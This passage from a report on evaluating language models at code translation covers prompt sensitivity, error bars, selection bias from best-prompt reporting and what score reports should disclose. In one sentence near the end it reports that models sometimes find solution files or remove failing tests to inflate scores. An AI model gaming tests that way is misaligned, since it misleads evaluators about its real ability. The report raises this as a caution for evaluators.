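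*CodeTransBenchmark* chose its prompt by testing four of its eight models. The formatting example in that prompt lowered the score of Dolphin-Phi-2, the smallest, from 6.09% to 3.79%, though it would have ranked last with either prompt. The other four models ran with only one prompt, so the effect of the choice on their scores is unknown. Phi-3-mini finished only 1.2 points ahead of Mistral, a gap that a much smaller drop than Dolphin-Phi-2's could have created or hidden.

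The main alternative is to find a good prompt for each model. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared six models at their best-performing prompts on seven benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by 6%, and the ranking of the models changed on five benchmarks. o3 Mini, a reasoning model, gained less from better prompts than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, so its lead over that model shrank.

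Tuning the prompt for each model creates a different kind of unfairness if some models get more tuning than others. A laboratory may spend weeks on the prompt for its own model, which it knows well, then run a rival model with whatever prompt is at hand. Equal effort is hard to define, but an evaluator can at least give every model the same list of candidate prompts and the same number of trial runs. Testing the whole list on every model also provides the mean and fixed-prompt scores, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide in advance which score to compare.

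Testing every model with the same prompt remains the right choice when the user can't change the prompt, for example when a product sends one built-in request to interchangeable models. The results are a poor guide for a team that will adapt the prompt to whichever model it buys.

### Uncertainty from tasks and sampled answers

Before blaming the prompt for a difference between two scores, an evaluator has to know how large a difference chance would produce. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger collection of similar tasks. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on that whole collection. If a share s of n tasks passes, then

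standard error = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

For a model that translates 70% of 164 tasks correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 164), or about 3.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 63% to 77%.

This uncertainty arises because another sample of tasks might have been easier or harder, and because another run of the model might have produced different answers to the same tasks. In one of Miller's examples, the chances of success on the tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a third of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from the choice of tasks and two-thirds from sampling the answers. Averaging two answers per task removes a third of the total variance, and averaging four removes half. Tang and colleagues' 20 answers per program would remove 63%, close to the maximum of two-thirds.

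Tao and colleagues nearly eliminated sampling variation by using a temperature of 0.01, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose because it can increase the differences between tasks. At temperature zero, a model may always solve a task that it would otherwise solve 60% of the time, and always fail one that it would otherwise solve 40% of the time. In Miller's example, the variance from tasks alone becomes as large as the total variance of a single answer at normal temperature. Sampling more answers per task can't reduce this variance because the answers are all the same.

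The standard error of an average over several languages must also account for correlation between results. Each CodeLlama average covers 2,132 translations of the same 164 problems into 13 languages, and a model that misreads a Python program may fail to translate it into many of the languages. The standard error of the 34-billion-parameter model's 51.0% would be 1.1 points if all 2,132 results were independent, and 3.9 points, as for 164 tasks, if success on a problem were always the same in every language.

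The true standard error lies between these extremes, and Miller gives a formula that calculates it from the correlations within each group of related tasks. On MGSM, a mathematics test that repeats its questions in many languages, the corrected standard error was 1.62 points instead of 0.86. CodeLlama's 34-billion-parameter model trails the 13-billion-parameter model by 12.5 points, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance even in the worst case. With two examples in the prompt, the larger model leads by 6.2 points. That lead would still be too large to attribute to chance after a correction like the one for MGSM, but not in the worst case, unless a problem-by-problem comparison showed a more consistent advantage.

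### Why more tasks don't remove the effect of the prompt

A standard error based only on tasks and answers describes the score under one prompt. If the evaluator wants to know how a model does with prompts of a certain kind, the choice of prompt is another source of chance. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds it to the calculation. For one model at one temperature, with n tasks, v prompts and r answers to each task under each prompt, a shortened version of the formula is

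variance of the mean score = T/n + P/v + I/(n × v) + A/(n × v × r)

T is the variance between tasks, and P is the variance between prompts. I is the variance from prompts suiting some tasks better than others, and A is the variance from sampling answers. P isn't divided by the number of tasks, so a larger benchmark doesn't reduce the variance that comes from prompts alone.

Suppose a model's score varies across reasonable wordings of a request with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one prompt and 164 tasks, which contribute 3.6 points of uncertainty, the total uncertainty is √(3.6² + 3²), or 4.7 points. Ten times as many tasks would reduce it to 3.2 points, and no number of tasks could bring it below 3. An evaluator who ignored the effect of the prompt would calculate an uncertainty of 1.1 points for the larger benchmark and be far too confident in the result.

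Messing shows this with language models that judged pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt should have contained the average over all judges and prompts 95% of the time. With 2,000 comparisons, they did so only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed them around a result specific to that judge and prompt.

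A prompt distorts a comparison of two models only to the extent that it affects their scores differently, because any effect they share cancels out. This interaction between model and prompt made it impossible to rank the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama from one prompt, but it barely affected the comparison of the two smaller models.

### A paired test of two prompts

Comparing results task by task removes much of the remaining uncertainty, because a task that is hard under one prompt is usually hard under another. Suppose a model translates 115 of 164 programs directly and 122 after explaining them:

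| | Passes after explanation | Fails after explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes directly | 110 | 5 |
| Fails directly | 12 | 37 |

Explaining fixes 12 programs and breaks 5, a net gain of 7 programs, or 4.3 points. The other 147 programs have the same result under both prompts, so they don't help to decide which prompt is better. If the prompts were equally good, the chance that explaining would give the better result on 12 or more of the 17 programs that differ is 9,402/131,072, or 7.2%. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in favour of the direct prompt gives a p-value of about 0.14. A gain of 4.3 points on this test set is therefore compatible with no effect.

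The standard error of the gain is 2.5 points when calculated from the paired results and 4.9 points when calculated from the two scores as if they came from different tasks. Pairing only requires keeping the result for each task, but readers who have only the two published percentages can't do it.

With the same rates of fixed and broken programs, an evaluator would need about 440 tasks for an 80% chance of a significant result. HumanEval has only 164, but collecting more answers per task can also raise that chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applied paired comparisons to all pairs of models on several benchmarks and found that random variation in the answers typically contributed more noise than the choice of tasks.

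The same calculation works for two models under one prompt, but a significant result then applies only to that prompt. When Sclar and colleagues compared the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, 14% of the time one model led by at least 2 points in one format and trailed by at least 2 points in another. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 samples, so someone who tested only one format would have been confident in a ranking that the other format reversed.

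### The bias from reporting the best prompt

A model's highest measured score across several prompts is usually an overestimate. If ten equally good prompts get scores that differ only by chance, the highest will on average exceed the true score by 1.54 standard errors. The excess is 0.56 standard errors for two prompts, 1.16 for five and 2.51 for a hundred.

On 164 tasks with a true score of 70%, the excess for ten prompts would be 5.5 points if their errors were independent. In practice, all ten prompts run on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises every score together, and only the errors that differ between prompts contribute to the excess. If these errors make up two-thirds of the variance, as sampling does in Miller's example, the excess is about 4.5 points.

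A laboratory that reports its own model's best score from ten prompts and a rival's score from one would therefore show an average lead of 4 or 5 points, even if the models were equally good. The lowest of the ten scores would be too low by the same amount on average. The gap between the best and worst of ten equally good prompts would therefore average about 9 points in this example, so a gap of that size is not by itself evidence that a model is sensitive to wording.

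Messing applies the formula to Chatbot Arena, where a team tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 before launch and published only the top scorer. If one language model with one prompt replaced the human voters in the matches studied, picking the best of 27 equally good variants would raise the chosen variant's Arena rating by an expected 56 points. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce this increase to 32 points.

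Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check a chosen prompt on new samples. Those samples were not used to choose the prompt, so the score on them is free of selection bias. But with a benchmark of only 164 tasks, using half to choose a prompt and half to score it raises the standard error from 3.6 to 5.1 points. Choosing on few tasks is also unreliable. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) varied random seeds and the size of the test set, and found that the order of the prompts was particularly unstable on small subsets.

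### Testing a range of prompts

Sclar and colleagues developed FormatSpread to measure how much a model's score varies across plausible prompt formats. It uses a set of rules to generate formats with the same words but different separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering. For example, a line beginning "Answer:" might become "ANSWER -". It reports the interval from the lowest score to the highest, and the width of that interval is the spread.

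Running hundreds of formats on every sample would be expensive, so FormatSpread concentrates on those that look extreme:

1. Test formats on small batches of samples and count the right and wrong answers for each.
2. Use the counts to calculate a range of plausible accuracies for each format, which is wide for formats with few results.
3. Draw a random value from each range and test the format with the highest value on another batch. Formats that have done well or remain uncertain therefore get more tests.
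4. After spending half the budget on finding the best format, use the other half to find the worst by choosing the lowest value each time.

Across the models and tasks tested, the median spread among ten random formats per task was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76. The tasks were all classification, and most of the results came from comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, the method that Hua and colleagues found especially sensitive to templates. These results can't be used to predict the spread when programs are scored by running tests.

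Mizrahi and colleagues varied the wording instead. They had GPT-3.5 write about 5,000 paraphrases of instructions and checked them by hand, then tested 20 models on 39 tasks. In requests for a word without a certain letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's accuracy by an average of 28 points and raised a larger version's by 46.

They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the models rank identically under every prompt and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder ones. For 15 of these 25 tasks, they also found two paraphrases that gave mostly opposite rankings. However, a search for the most contradictory pair will pick up a lot of noise, because 200 paraphrases form almost 20,000 pairs and each paraphrase ran on only 100 samples.

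A model's mean score across prompt wordings could be far below its best score. On a rhyming task, Falcon and Vicuna tied for first place with best scores of 74%, while their means were 17% and 15%. A developer who found the right wording could use either model, but most people who typed a request would get poor results.

PromptEval, the method of Maia Polo and colleagues, estimates the whole distribution of scores from a small sample of prompt and task combinations. In its simplest form, it gives each prompt a strength θ and each task a difficulty β, and assumes that

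chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

PromptEval spreads the available runs evenly over prompts and tasks, then finds the strength of each prompt and the difficulty of each task that best fit the results. A prompt whose strength equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. PromptEval uses these values to predict the results of the combinations it didn't run. Each prompt's estimated score combines its observed results with these predictions.

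Evaluators can then read percentiles from the distribution. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what a user with no experience writing prompts might get. The 95th percentile is a less extreme alternative to the best score. Estimating percentiles near either end takes more runs than estimating the median.

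The formula assumes that a better prompt is better for every task. Asking for an explanation may violate this assumption, since Tang and colleagues found that it helped on hard programs and possibly hurt on easy ones. PromptEval would still estimate the average effect of such a prompt, but it couldn't represent how the effect differs between hard and easy programs. The method seems better suited to paraphrases of one request than to a mix of prompts that ask for a direct translation and prompts that ask for an explanation.

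### How often the order changes in newer models

The rankings of newer models still change with the prompt. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, stray punctuation, personas and paraphrases to established benchmarks. A single kind of change altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases. However, a swap between two closely matched models counts as a change in order, and for some kinds of change the old and new rankings remained very similar, with correlations above 0.9.

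The closed models' scores also fell on multiple-choice tests. The most harmful paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.4 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 5.7. The most harmful change to individual words or letters lowered their scores by 6.5 and 9.3 points, respectively. Many of these word and letter changes have no equivalent in code translation because a typo in the source can produce a different program, so an evaluator could apply them only to the surrounding instructions.

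Romanou and colleagues also divide the variation in each model's results into parts due to question difficulty and to prompts. Prompts account for about half of the variation in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the closed ones. They ran each combination of question and prompt only once, so the prompts' share includes random variation in the answers, and they call it an upper bound.

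*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested how well 11 models follow instructions worded in different ways. Depending on the wording, between 7% and 24% of model pairs changed order. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first to fifth in the most disruptive case, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third.

Other results suggest that changing the prompt rarely reverses a large difference between models. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, the typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 across three prompts, while the best and worst of the 15 models were 0.242 apart. Some models moved seven places, but they were in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close, and the top and bottom groups stayed separate. Maia Polo and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest average of their 15 models on MMLU under all 100 templates. In Gao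 and colleagues' test of code translation, most ranks likewise stayed the same across three wordings.

The largest effects often come from prompts that lead models to answer in an unexpected form. When Messing tested four wordings on MMLU, average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%, and the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth wording didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many of the responses. Counting those as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%. Code-translation models rank differently under different extraction rules, which shows how easily such failures can decide a comparison.

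### The cost of testing more prompts

The costs in the table come from different tasks and models, so they give only a rough idea of what each approach would cost for code translation.

| Source | What the method estimates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | Standard errors and paired differences | No extra runs if the results for each task exist |
| Sclar and colleagues | Highest and lowest score over many formats | Under $10 per task for 320 formats on GPT-3.5 |
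| Mizrahi and colleagues | Mean and best score over paraphrases | About 6.5 million answers for the full study |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Distribution of scores over 100 templates | Two to four times a single-prompt test |
| Romanou and colleagues | Shares of variation due to questions and prompts | About 300 GPU-hours for the open models |
| Messing | Total uncertainty and the best way to reduce it | A small pilot study, then a design to suit the budget |

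Mizrahi and colleagues also estimated the mean and best scores of OpenAI's models without running every paraphrase on every sample. For the mean, they picked a random paraphrase for each sample, so that a single pass through the test covered many wordings, and repeated this 20 times. For the best score, they ran every paraphrase on ten samples, the top 100 on another ten, and only the top ten on the rest.

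Messing's pilot study runs a few tasks with several prompts and repeated answers, estimates how much each source adds to the variance, and calculates which addition would reduce the error most. On a safety benchmark judged by language models, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, at 120 times the cost, cut it by only another 5%. On MMLU, which uses an answer key instead of judges, the calculated best choice was to add questions first, and prompts only after the questions ran out. Code translation is also scored without judges, by automatic tests, so it may follow the MMLU pattern as long as every prompt produces answers that the software can extract.

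*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a framework for evaluating software-engineering systems, sets the number of runs by weighing the precision needed against the cost, instead of using a round number such as 100.

Testing several prompts adds only modest work for short functions. Ten prompts on 164 tasks require 1,640 translations per model and language pair, half the 3,280 that Tang and colleagues' 20 answers per program would require on a set of that size. Whole repositories add much more work because each new prompt or agent requires repeating long runs.

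Researchers can sometimes reanalyse existing results instead of running new tests. Messing treated agent software as a form of prompt and reanalysed 22,198 runs of 17 models with six agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The published uncertainty intervals accounted only for variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, and they separated four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing also included variation between tasks and in how well each model worked with each agent, the intervals separated none of the pairs.

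## What a report of a code-translation score should contain

Most of the choices that affect a code-translation score take one line each to describe, but recent studies report only some of them. As a result, GPT-3.5's scores on two benchmarks can differ by about 30 points without readers having enough information to find out why.

### What recent studies disclose

Gong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 28 models on 1,000 translation tasks between C++, Java and Python, mainly to measure how fast the translated programs run. The table compares what they disclose about their main test with the disclosures in three other recent studies.

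| | Gong and colleagues | *CodeTransBenchmark* | Chen, Xu and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Printed | Printed | Shortened, with more in a separate download | Source of the template named |
| Worked examples | None | One, to show the format | None | None |
| Target signature | None shown | Not needed for whole programs | Supplied | None |
| Reasoning setting | On or off, for Claude 4 | No reasoning models | No reasoning models as translators | Effort level for three models |
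| Temperature | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Answers per task | 1 | 1 | 10, in three repeats | Three prompts, answers per prompt not stated |
| Extraction rule | Not stated | Explained and compared with three others | Not in the description of the set-up | A single code block, otherwise a second model finds the program |
| Other prompts scored | Three, on three models | Three, on two to four models | Two that use pseudocode, on all models | All three, with results for each |
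| Error range on pass rates | None | None | None | None |

*CodeTransBenchmark* discloses the most about its prompt. It is the only one of the four that explains how it used test scores to choose which prompt to keep.

The missing error ranges matter when results are close. Gong and colleagues ran each correct translation five times to measure its running time reliably, but they took only one answer per task for the pass rate. Claude 4 passed 93.4% of the tasks and DeepSeek's chat model passed 91.9%. If the tasks were independent, the standard error of that 1.5-point difference would be about 1.2 points, so chance could easily account for it. The 1,000 tasks also come from only 357 problems, which could increase the uncertainty.

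Studies also differ in how well they justify a setting. *BabelCoder* (2025), which describes a multi-agent translation system, uses a temperature of 0.8. It reports that this value balanced variety and relevance in experiments, but gives no scores for other values. *UniPar* (2025), a study of translating programs for parallel computers, reports the comparison behind its choice of 0.2. It tested three temperatures with three limits on answer length and found that programs compiled more often and more consistently at low temperatures. The best temperature for producing correct programs could be different.

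Good disclosure needs little space. One table in *Multi-LCB* (2026), a benchmark for writing programs in 12 languages, gives the temperature, marks the models that ran in reasoning mode, and adds a ± figure to each average of ten runs. For example, gpt-oss-120B scored 70.1 ± 2.4 in Rust at medium reasoning effort.

Even so, a report should say in words what each error range measures. The ten runs used the same problems, so their ± leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. The same model's overall average is 68.0 ± 5.5, where the ± matches the spread between its 12 language scores, which is a different quantity.

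### Two benchmarks that disagree

Gong and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both tested translation between Java and Python, and several models appear in both studies. These are their pass rates:

| Model | Gong and colleagues, Java to Python | Gong and colleagues, Python to Java | Gao and colleagues, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.3% | 94.1% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek, chat model | 96.6% | 95.3% | 82.1% |
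| DeepSeek, reasoning model | 80.4% | 68.2% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.0% | 66.5% | 90.3% |
| o3-mini | 95.3% | 94.1% | 92.8% |

GPT-3.5 scores 26 to 28 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the first study and 24 points lower in the second. The order of DeepSeek's two models also reverses.

Differences in the tasks explain part of this. Gao and colleagues added tests to catch more errors, which would lower scores, while Gong and colleagues discarded 217 tasks that none of their models had solved, which would raise scores. But neither choice explains why, in Gong and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower than the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, which passed about 80% of the tasks in each direction.

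A more likely cause is that some good answers never reached the tests intact. A reasoning model can reach its length limit before it writes the code, or present the code in a form that the extraction software doesn't recognise. Gao and colleagues capped answers at 16,384 tokens and used a second model to find programs that their first extraction rule missed. Gong and colleagues state neither a length limit nor an extraction rule. The good results for o3-mini show that any such problem didn't affect every reasoning model. Reading a few dozen of Gemini's failed answers would probably show whether this happened.

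The comparison also shows gaps that the first table doesn't cover. Gong and colleagues identify most commercial models by product name, and a company can use the same name for a newer model. Gao and colleagues give dated versions for some models, but they name GeeksforGeeks as a source of their translation tasks in one part of the paper and HackerRank, another practice site, in another. A report therefore needs the exact model version and a list of the tasks as well as the prompt.

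### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's practices as preliminary, voluntary and mainly for the technical staff who run evaluations. The guide covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

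*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) built on that draft. In this guide, the network of nine countries and the European Union says outside evaluators should always score every model's answers by the same criteria. Whether every model should also get the same prompt depends on the purpose of the test. Evaluators should keep the prompt fixed if they want to know how well it works, but look for one that suits the model if they want to know what the model can do.

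The guide treats elicitation as a series of experiments. Evaluators should record each change to the prompt or settings, why they made it and what effect it had, even for versions they discarded. They should also keep the full answers, the prompt templates, the scoring settings, the model version and the name of the company that ran the model, because two companies may run the same model with different compression or input length limits.

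The guide tells evaluators to report the reasoning effort and the uncertainty with the results. It also asks them to document their prompts, but it doesn't require them to include the wording in the published report. It doesn't say how many prompts to try or how to give each model a fair share of tuning.

The guide advises evaluators to try out ideas on two to five tasks, tune the prompt on 70% to 80% of the set, and use the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. It refers them to the UK AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol for more detail.

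This split would make the final score less precise on a small benchmark. It would leave 33 to 49 of HumanEval's 164 problems for scoring. At a score of 70%, the standard error would be 6.5 to 8 points, compared with 3.6 for the full set. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more. A team could instead tune its prompt on CodeNet programs and keep all 164 HumanEval problems for the final score.

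According to the International Network, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A code-translation score reported without its prompt would not meet the reproducibility requirement, because nobody else could repeat the test. The report would also need evidence that the score measures translation and not, for instance, a faulty extraction rule (internal validity), and that it carries over to real use (external validity). These three requirements alone don't determine which prompt an evaluator should choose.

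### One result written up in two ways

Tang and colleagues' results for translating Python into R show how a true statement about a score can mislead. An abstract or a company's website might summarise them like this:

> Explaining the program first improves GPT-3.5's Python-to-R translation by 19%, to 48.0%.

Both numbers are correct. The direct prompt scored 40.4%, and 48.0% is 19% higher in relative terms. But the sentence omits that 48.0% is the best score among three explaining prompts, and that a direct prompt with four worked examples scored 56.4%. A reader would conclude that asking for explanations is the way to get good R code from this model, even though giving it examples worked better.

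An adequate summary is only a little longer:

When translating Python to R, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 40.4% with a direct prompt, 45.5% to 48.0% with three kinds of explanation, and 56.4% with a direct prompt and four worked examples. These are pass@1 scores with 20 answers per function.

The details can go in a table below it:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Up to 161 HumanEval functions, with the exact number and a list |
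| Information supplied | Python function without its English description, and the R signature |
| Scores with explanations | Short 46.9%, line by line 48.0%, detailed line by line 45.5%, all without worked examples |
| Source of the explanations | GPT-3.5 wrote one of each kind per function for translation into Java, and a script removed the parts about Java |
| Worked examples | The same four for every function, chosen partly to prevent mistakes that GPT-3.5 had made |
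| Sampling | Temperature 0.2 |
| Extraction | Full list of the strings that end an R answer |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of at most 3.9 points per score, for 161 functions |
| Other prompts | The three explaining prompts with four examples, with their scores, and any drafts that the researchers dropped |

The uncertainty entry helps readers judge which differences between scores could be due to chance. If each score has a standard error of 3.9 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5.5 points when calculated without pairing. By that cautious measure, the 16-point gain from worked examples is too large to attribute to chance, but the gains of 5 to 8 points from explanations could be due to chance. Reporting the pass rate for each function under each prompt would allow a more precise paired comparison. The 2.5-point gap among the three explanations is too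 small to identify the best one.

A report should also say how the examples were chosen, because anyone comparing models on the same prompt would need to know. Tang and colleagues chose some of their four examples with GPT-3.5's weaknesses in mind, so another model might gain less from them.

### What different readers need from a score

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can translate at least half of these functions into R. The same model, GPT-3.5, would fall below the threshold with the direct prompt or any of the three explaining prompts, but above it with the prompt that has four examples.

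A measured score is a lower bound, apart from sampling error, on what the model could achieve with the best possible prompt. One convincing result above the threshold is therefore enough to show that the model has the ability. A result below it shows only that the prompts tried so far didn't elicit the ability, so the report has to describe how hard the evaluators searched for better prompts. The rule must also specify how to treat uncertainty. The 95% interval around 56.4% starts at about 49%, just below the threshold, but a cautious developer would still apply the safeguards.

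This reasoning assumes the successes are genuine. The International Network warns that models sometimes find solution files or remove failing tests, and that evaluators can tune a prompt so closely to one set of tasks that the score no longer applies to others. Either problem can raise a score above the model's real ability.

In a ranking, the danger is that the prompt favours one model. In a side experiment, Gong and colleagues tested three models with different prompts:

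| Prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek chat | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request | 89.5% | 91.9% | 93.4% |
| With a request for efficient code | 89.4% | 90.2% | 91.6% |
| With the same request and two examples | 93.9% | 94.4% | 94.3% |

Claude 4 leads by 1.5 points with the basic request, but adding the two examples shrinks the gap between all three models to half a point. The examples seem to have caused the improvement, because asking for efficient code on its own (second row) didn't raise any of the pass rates. If DeepSeek had published its score with examples and Anthropic its score without them, DeepSeek's model would have appeared to lead by a point. A ranking should give the scores of all its models under each prompt, and treat models as tied if their order depends on the prompt.

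A company choosing a model needs the score for the prompt it will use. For GPT-3.5, the relevant figure is 40.4% if the company's software sends each function with a signature and no examples. If its programmers can write four good examples, 56.4% is a better guide, although their code may be harder than short practice functions.

Buyers should also look at the size of the tests and the time limit. Gong and colleagues found that 23.5% of correct translations took more than twice as much time or memory as the best translation of the same program. One Java function adds up square numbers until the total reaches a target, but CodeLlama's Python version kept going through every number up to the target. On large inputs, it took 116 seconds, while Claude 4's version took 0.02 seconds. CodeLlama's version would pass under the study's 180-second limit but fail under a one-minute limit.

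### Cost and a minimum for small teams

Small teams can't afford to run dozens of prompts, and the International Network leaves open which practices they should put first.

However, much of what the studies leave out would take almost no work to publish. The researchers already had the prompt wording, extraction rule, length limit and model version when they ran their tests. They can also publish a prompt template without leaking the benchmark to future models, because the template doesn't contain the test programs.

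Extra runs cost little for short functions. Two prompts on 164 tasks require 328 answers per model and language pair. At the average lengths that Wang and colleagues measured for direct translation from Java to Python, those answers total about 35,000 generated tokens for GPT-4o and 172,000 for o1-mini, including its hidden reasoning. Staff time is likely to cost more, since reading 100 failed answers at two minutes each takes over three hours.

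A reasonable minimum would be:

1. Before the first run, write down what the score is for and which prompts to test.
2. Give every model two direct prompts, one without worked examples and one with two to four. If the tests call a function by name, supply the target signature in both.
3. Take the examples, and any programs used for tuning, from outside the scored set.
4. Save the complete answers and check a sample of the failures by hand for each model and prompt.
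5. Publish both scores with their standard errors, and a file with the result for every task.
6. State the prompt wording, exact model version, provider, reasoning setting, temperature, number of answers, length limit, extraction rule and time limit. List any other prompts tried, with their scores.

The second prompt should contain worked examples because they have produced some of the largest changes in score, for both GPT-3.5 and the largest CodeLlama. Examples also show the expected answer format, so if the score jumps with them, the team should check whether format problems caused some of the first prompt's failures.

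Two prompts are too few to show how much a score varies across ordinary rewordings, and 164 tasks are too few to separate models that are only a few points apart. This minimum also wouldn't justify a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. That claim needs a much longer search for a better prompt, and a team that can't do one should describe the higher of its two scores as a lower bound on the model's ability.

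To limit the expense of testing on whole repositories, a small team could try both prompts on a few of the smaller ones, use one prompt for the full test, and publish the agent's version and built-in instructions with the result.
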